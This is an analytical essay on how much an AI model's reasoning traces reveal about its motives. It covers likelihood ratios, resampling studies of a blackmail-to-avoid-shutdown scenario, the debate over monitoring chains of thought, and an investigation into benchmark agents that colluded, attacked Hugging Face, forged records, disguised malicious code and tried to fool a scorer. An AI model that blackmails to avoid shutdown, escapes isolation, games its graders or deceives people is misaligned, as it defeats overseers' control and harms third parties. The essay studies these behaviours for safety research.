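Suppose a model deletes a file it was told to keep, and its trace includes the sentence "They shouldn't see this." One researcher reads the sentence as a confession. Another replies that models learn from a lot of fiction in which characters say such things before destroying evidence, so the model may only have continued a familiar scene. The researchers can still work out how much the sentence should change their minds, even though rereading it won't settle their disagreement.

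### What one sentence is worth

A sentence is evidence for a goal only if models write it more often when the goal is driving them than when it isn't. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often:

likelihood ratio = P(sentence, if the goal drove the act) ÷ P(sentence, if it did not)

Bayes' rule then gives the new odds that the goal drove the act, which are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

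The numbers in this example are invented. Before reading the trace, a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a wish to avoid oversight drove the deletion. The telling sentence appears in 60% of traces if it did and in 40% if it did not. Out of 1,000 such deletions, she should expect:

| | Goal drove the deletion | Something else did |
|---|---|---|
| Trace contains the sentence | 60 | 360 |
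| Trace does not contain it | 40 | 540 |

The sentence appears in 420 traces, and the goal drove the deletion in 60 of those, or 14%. The sentence is 1.5 times as likely to appear when the goal drove the deletion as when it didn't, so seeing it should raise a reader's estimate that the goal was the cause from 10% to about 14%.

A reader who thinks the sentence is ten times more probable when the goal is present will estimate a 53% chance that the model has the goal. That would be right if the sentence appeared in only 6% of the other traces, or 54 traces instead of 360. She may understand correctly how a model that avoids oversight writes, but she underestimates how often models without that goal write the same words.

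The same arithmetic applies to a trace with nothing suspicious in it. The goal drove the deletion in 40 of the 580 traces without the sentence, or 7%, so a trace like this should lower her estimate only from 10% to 7%. A reader who took it as ten-to-one evidence that the goal didn't drive the deletion would lower the estimate to about 1%.

Several suspicious sentences in one trace can seem like stronger evidence than they are, because they aren't independent. A model continues from what it has already written, so one line about hiding something makes another more likely whatever the model's goals are. Five independent sentences with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of 7.6, enough to raise a probability of 10% to 46%, but when all five come from the same trace, the fifth may add almost nothing.

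Nobody knows these rates for a real model and a real goal. Researchers can estimate the 40% by collecting traces from situations where the goal can't affect the model's reasoning. The 60% is harder to estimate because that requires a model known to have the goal. Researchers sometimes train a "model organism", a model with a deliberately chosen flaw, but its traces may not resemble those of a model that acquired the same flaw by accident.

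### Why a striking sentence seems to prove more

People tend to judge a suspicious sentence by how well it fits the story they have in mind, which addresses only the numerator of the likelihood ratio. A dull sentence with the same ratio would worry far fewer people. Macar and colleagues, for example, quote the sentence "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" from their traces. It fits the story of a machine fighting for its life so well that other sources are hard to imagine, though it could also come from novels, films or the wording of the prompt.

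Fluency could have a similar effect. When a trace leads smoothly from a motive to an act, the reader already has an explanation and may stop looking for others. A smooth trace can also make her too trusting. If the model weighs the user's interests in an orderly way and settles on a sensible plan, the trace looks like the work of a helpful model, but a model with a hidden goal might well write the same thing, since developers train models to sound helpful. If both kinds of model would write it equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the trace should not reassure anyone.

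We don't know how large these effects are. The experiments on fluency and tone measured whether people accepted answers, not what they concluded about a model's motives, and nobody has tested how fluency or tone affects AI safety researchers. Participants in Park and colleagues' study found more faults in reasoning when they disagreed with its verdict, so a researcher who expects a model to scheme could read the same trace differently from one who doesn't.

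In hint tests, traces often leave out a hint that changed the answer, and a reader may conclude that the model hid it. Macar and colleagues propose a less sinister explanation called nudged reasoning, in which the model reasons genuinely but with a bias. They also point out that hints usually don't change the answer, which would be odd if the model simply adopted the hinted answer and then made up a case for it. If they are right, a trace can be misleading as a whole even when a reader couldn't call any one sentence in it a lie.

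### Self-preservation in the blackmail scenario

Some of the most widely discussed traces come from *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which models appeared to blackmail someone to save themselves. In the version that Macar and colleagues used, a model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a consulting firm, and reads the company's email. It learns that the firm will wipe it in about seven minutes, at 5 p.m., and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose him. Their traces often mention survival, which is easy to read as the motive.

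Macar and colleagues tested whether those statements affected the decision. They used four models with downloadable parameters: two Qwen models, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek R1. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from every sentence in them. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the sentences by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, planning or self-preservation. It also classified each outcome, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

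Because a model may restate a deleted idea, the researchers looked for the closest match later in the trace, resampled from there, and repeated this until no similar sentence came back. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They then used Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the outcomes when the sentence was present with the outcomes when its content was missing from the whole trace. This divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 if they are identical.

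Self-preservation statements were the least resilient in all four models and disappeared after roughly one to four rounds. Removing them changed the outcomes only slightly, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of about two to four percentage points if blackmail and no blackmail were equally likely. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle and threaten to reveal the affair, were harder to remove and had a larger effect on the outcomes.

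The extra rounds of resampling were essential to this result. With a single round, all the categories of sentence seemed about equally important.

The researchers also inserted self-preservation statements into traces. This had almost no effect on the blackmail rate, even when the model had generated the statements itself. Inserting other self-generated sentences, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, sometimes eliminated blackmail completely, so the method could detect an effect.

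The sentences that a reader would probably quote as the motive were among the least influential in the trace. Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences are more like after-the-fact rationalizations than causes. That is a reasonable reading of what the sentences did, but it leaves open whether the models had a goal of self-preservation.

One reason is that deleting a statement about survival leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt, and the model can act on them without mentioning them again. The same was probably true of the sprint length in Levy and colleagues' experiment.

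A sentence can also be good evidence of a cause without being a cause itself. A thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, but changing the reading won't cure the patient. If a drive for self-preservation produced both the blackmail and the talk of survival, removing the talk would leave the blackmail in place. Resampling measures how a sentence affects the rest of the trace. The likelihood ratio concerns what makes the sentence appear, which the experiment did not measure. It started only from traces that ended in blackmail, so it can't show whether talk of survival is more common in those traces than in traces where the model accepted the shutdown.

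The prompt is a separate reason to discount such talk, because it instructs the model to analyze what the situation implies for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". A model that follows this instruction will probably write about its survival whatever drives its decision, which pushes the likelihood ratio toward 1.

Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't claim it is definitive, because they worked only with text and the model's internal state may differ from what it writes. They also studied self-preservation in only one scenario. They argue that the result still deserves to be taken seriously because a model working through a complicated situation often has to write down its goals and conclusions to use them. If focusing on survival doesn't change the model's behavior, survival is less likely to explain that behavior.

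### The dispute over traces as evidence

That argument is part of a wider disagreement among researchers over whether traces are poor evidence about what drives a model or among the best evidence available.

The sceptical paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on scheming AI with the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers who worked closely with the apes collected striking anecdotes and credited the animals with more language than later analysis supported. Summerfield and colleagues find similar habits in studies of scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes and a readiness to attribute human motives. A quoted line from a trace is this kind of anecdote unless the researcher also reports how often such lines appear and how often they appear when the model lacks the motive they suggest.

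Barez and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a trace alone isn't enough to explain how a model works. Kambhampati and colleagues object even to calling the intermediate tokens thoughts. The experiments with meaningless traces suggest that these tokens can help the model without meaning anything to a reader. If so, a sentence about survival need not be a report about the model at all. Du and colleagues also cite work that describes some traces as performative because the model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer.

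The defenders' main argument is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. If a task needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results to use later, and a reader can see them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, took this position in August 2025, and so did *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025). As Du and colleagues summarize it, the shared claim is that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. The experiment with hints hidden in long multiplications supports this, because models rarely followed a hint without mentioning it.

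Du and colleagues found that when the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered math problems wrongly in thinking mode, its wrong answer was already likely at the first step in only 12.4% of responses. In 59%, the probability of that answer climbed gradually over the trace. So in most of these cases, the trace wasn't a rationalization of an answer the model already had. When Qwen models worked without thinking mode on problems from a hard mathematics competition, almost every response had at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer.

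*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) defends traces on practical grounds. It argues that a monitor that reads them will miss some misbehavior but catch some that nothing else would, so developers would be unwise to give it up. The paper calls this opportunity fragile because changes in how developers train models could make traces less informative.

The sceptics and defenders are partly arguing about different uses of a trace. The sceptics deny that a trace explains why a model did something, while the defenders mostly claim that it can reveal what the model is about to do. A monitor that reads "send Kyle an email threatening to expose the affair" can stop the email even if no one understands the model's motive.

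The defenders' argument from necessity is also much stronger for plans than for motives. To blackmail Kyle, a model has to connect several emails, notice that he controls the wipe, and compose a threat. It probably needs to write some of that down, but it doesn't need to write down why it wants to avoid the wipe, any more than a chess player has to write down that she wants to win. Macar and colleagues found that planning sentences affected the outcome and statements of motive barely did, which fits this distinction. A researcher can therefore accept the argument and still give little weight to a model's stated reasons.

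### Inferring motives after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

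Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying why the agents carried out the attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

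Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. As far as the investigators know, the agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. In their traces and messages, the agents said they did this because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended vulnerability. That belief is the best-supported part of their account, but it was false, because OpenAI had not set up such a check.

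This is much stronger evidence than a quoted motive because the belief appears in both private reasoning and messages to other agents. It also explains behavior that would otherwise make little sense, such as the effort agents put into forging their own records.

The claim about the main motive for the attack rests on weaker evidence. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason it could find:

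| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or transcripts from private datasets | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Of the 100 agents, 97 were tagged as interested in the scorer, but this may reveal little about why they joined the attack. By then, most of the messages on the board had been about tricking the scorer for at least a day, so nearly every agent reading them might have expressed an interest in it, whatever its reason for joining. If 95 out of 100 would have done so anyway, the tag hardly helps distinguish between the explanations. The table has no comparison group, and 89 of the same 100 agents were also tagged as looking for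 solutions or transcripts.

The investigators ranked the motives using a second judgment by the AI analyst, which classified understanding or accessing the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues say that the two were often hard to tell apart and that they didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. In the reasoning they quote, JAN183411, an agent that became a coordinator of the attack, mentions retrieving "prior agents' hidden logs for exact task", which fits a search for solutions at least as well as an interest in the scorer. The circumstances support their conclusion better than the classifications do, because many agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible and so had little reason to look for a solution.

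Wijk and colleagues also describe agents as motivated to help their peers. The agents' actions give the traces some support, since several agents risked their own chances by running experiments to give the others information about the scorer. However, some of them had already seen a flag they thought would disqualify them, so they believed they had little to lose. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An OpenAI researcher also said that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. A trained habit of going along with teammates' requests could produce the same actions and talk of altruism.

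Agents often reasoned in their traces about getting past automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about deceiving people. This is less reassuring if agents that mean to deceive people seldom write that down. At least one agent misled people by submitting malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository with a description that made it look like temporary diagnostics.

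The AI analyst that wrote up this case did not clearly say the behavior was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review it, that analyst suggested the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol, as an analyst, often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they worry that its summaries were too charitable. Copies of the same model also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

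Several other limits affect how far anyone can check the account:

- About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI had locked away after the incident. The investigators couldn't query it, so they couldn't test whether changing an agent's situation would have changed its behavior.
- About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked in places. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, and they found no evidence of agents manipulating their reasoning text to fool the scorer.
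- OpenAI could remove non-public information and allowed only thirty raw quotations from the traces, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. They state that, except where they say otherwise, the removals did not affect their conclusions.

The traces may be more candid because the agents seemed not to care whether anyone read their reasoning. They worked hard to falsify records of their actions, yet rarely seemed to worry that the scorer might see their plans to do so. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that the agents may have had little practice at making their reasoning look good because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

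Even a perfect reading of these transcripts would only show what the agents were doing during one week. The investigation's scope did not include whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances or how training produced the behavior. METR thinks a full investigation should cover both and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A claim that the model has a lasting goal, such as winning at any cost, would need that kind of evidence.

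### Checks a researcher can run

Researchers can avoid many weaknesses in these arguments if they can run the model again. Each check rules out a different alternative explanation, so which one to run first depends on the claim.

**Resampling.** If removing a sentence's content from the whole trace leaves the decision unchanged, as in the blackmail experiment, the decision didn't depend on that sentence from that point on. Resampling can't rule out a goal that could affect the decision without the sentence. It also takes so much compute that Macar and colleagues currently recommend it for later analysis, not for monitoring a model as it runs.

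**Changing the alleged motive in the prompt.** To test for self-preservation, a researcher can rewrite the emails so that nobody plans to wipe Alex and leave everything else the same. If the blackmail rate doesn't change, the threat of being wiped can't explain it. Lynch and colleagues ran a control of this kind in which the models faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals, and none of them blackmailed anyone. This shows that the threat or the conflict mattered, but it can't show which, because the control removed both. It also can't show why the threat would matter. A model might resist the wipe because it values its own survival, or because it is continuing a story in which machines resist being shut down. The equivalent test for the Hugging Face attack would be to tell some agents that no scorer would read their transcripts and see whether they still attacked.

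**Control transcripts** supply the denominator of the likelihood ratio. In the example of the deleted file, the researcher would collect traces in which the model deletes files it is supposed to delete, and count how often it writes "They shouldn't see this." If the sentence is just as common there, it doesn't help distinguish the suspicious case from ordinary ones. The controls have to resemble the suspicious case closely. Traces about cooking would contain few remarks about hiding files, which would make the sentence look far more incriminating than it is.

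**Blind coding by several readers.** Readers who know that a trace ended in blackmail more easily see menace in its early sentences. To prevent this, a researcher can cut each trace off before the act, mix it with controls, and have several people label it without knowing the outcome or the hypothesis. She should measure their agreement before they discuss their labels, which Shen and colleagues didn't do. This method guards against hindsight and any one reader's expectations, but not against errors that readers share. Levy and colleagues' participants often agreed on the wrong sentence. Levy and colleagues argue for treating reasoning text as an artifact to investigate rather than taking it at face value, even when everyone reads it the same way.

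**Counts instead of chosen quotations.** A researcher with a thousand transcripts can find a quotation to support almost any theory. Counting how often a sentence appears prevents this, and it can also turn a weak clue into a strong one. Suppose again that the telling sentence appears in 60% of traces if the goal drives the model and in 40% if it doesn't. If the researcher runs the model 100 times and finds the sentence 58 times, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.5 to the power of 16 (58 traces with the sentence minus 42 without it), or about 660. That would raise the probability that the goal drives the model from 10% to almost 99%. This result depends on the two rates being accurate. If careful controls showed that models without the goal write the sentence 58% of the time, the same count would be slight evidence against the goal.

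Counting remarks across many traces can also reveal an influence that no single trace mentions. Macar and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, decide whether to interview job applicants whose résumés were identical except for names suggesting their sex and ethnicity. Traces in such tests virtually never mention either one, so any single trace could pass for a fair assessment. The researchers generated 500 traces for each version of eight résumés and compared how often different remarks appeared, such as that the applicant was overqualified. Remarks that made an interview more likely tended to be more common for the applicants the model favored. The correlation was modest, at 0.25, but on average the differences in remarks statistically accounted for 77.5% of the names' effect.

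Probes of a model's activations can sometimes detect an influence that the trace omits. But a probe that detects the idea of shutdown may be picking up only that the model has read an email about it. To show that the idea affects the model's behavior, researchers have to change those activations and see whether the behavior changes too, as they did when they swapped the answers inside the math graders. They also need to know how a goal is represented in the activations, and a wish to survive is harder to identify there than the number 28.
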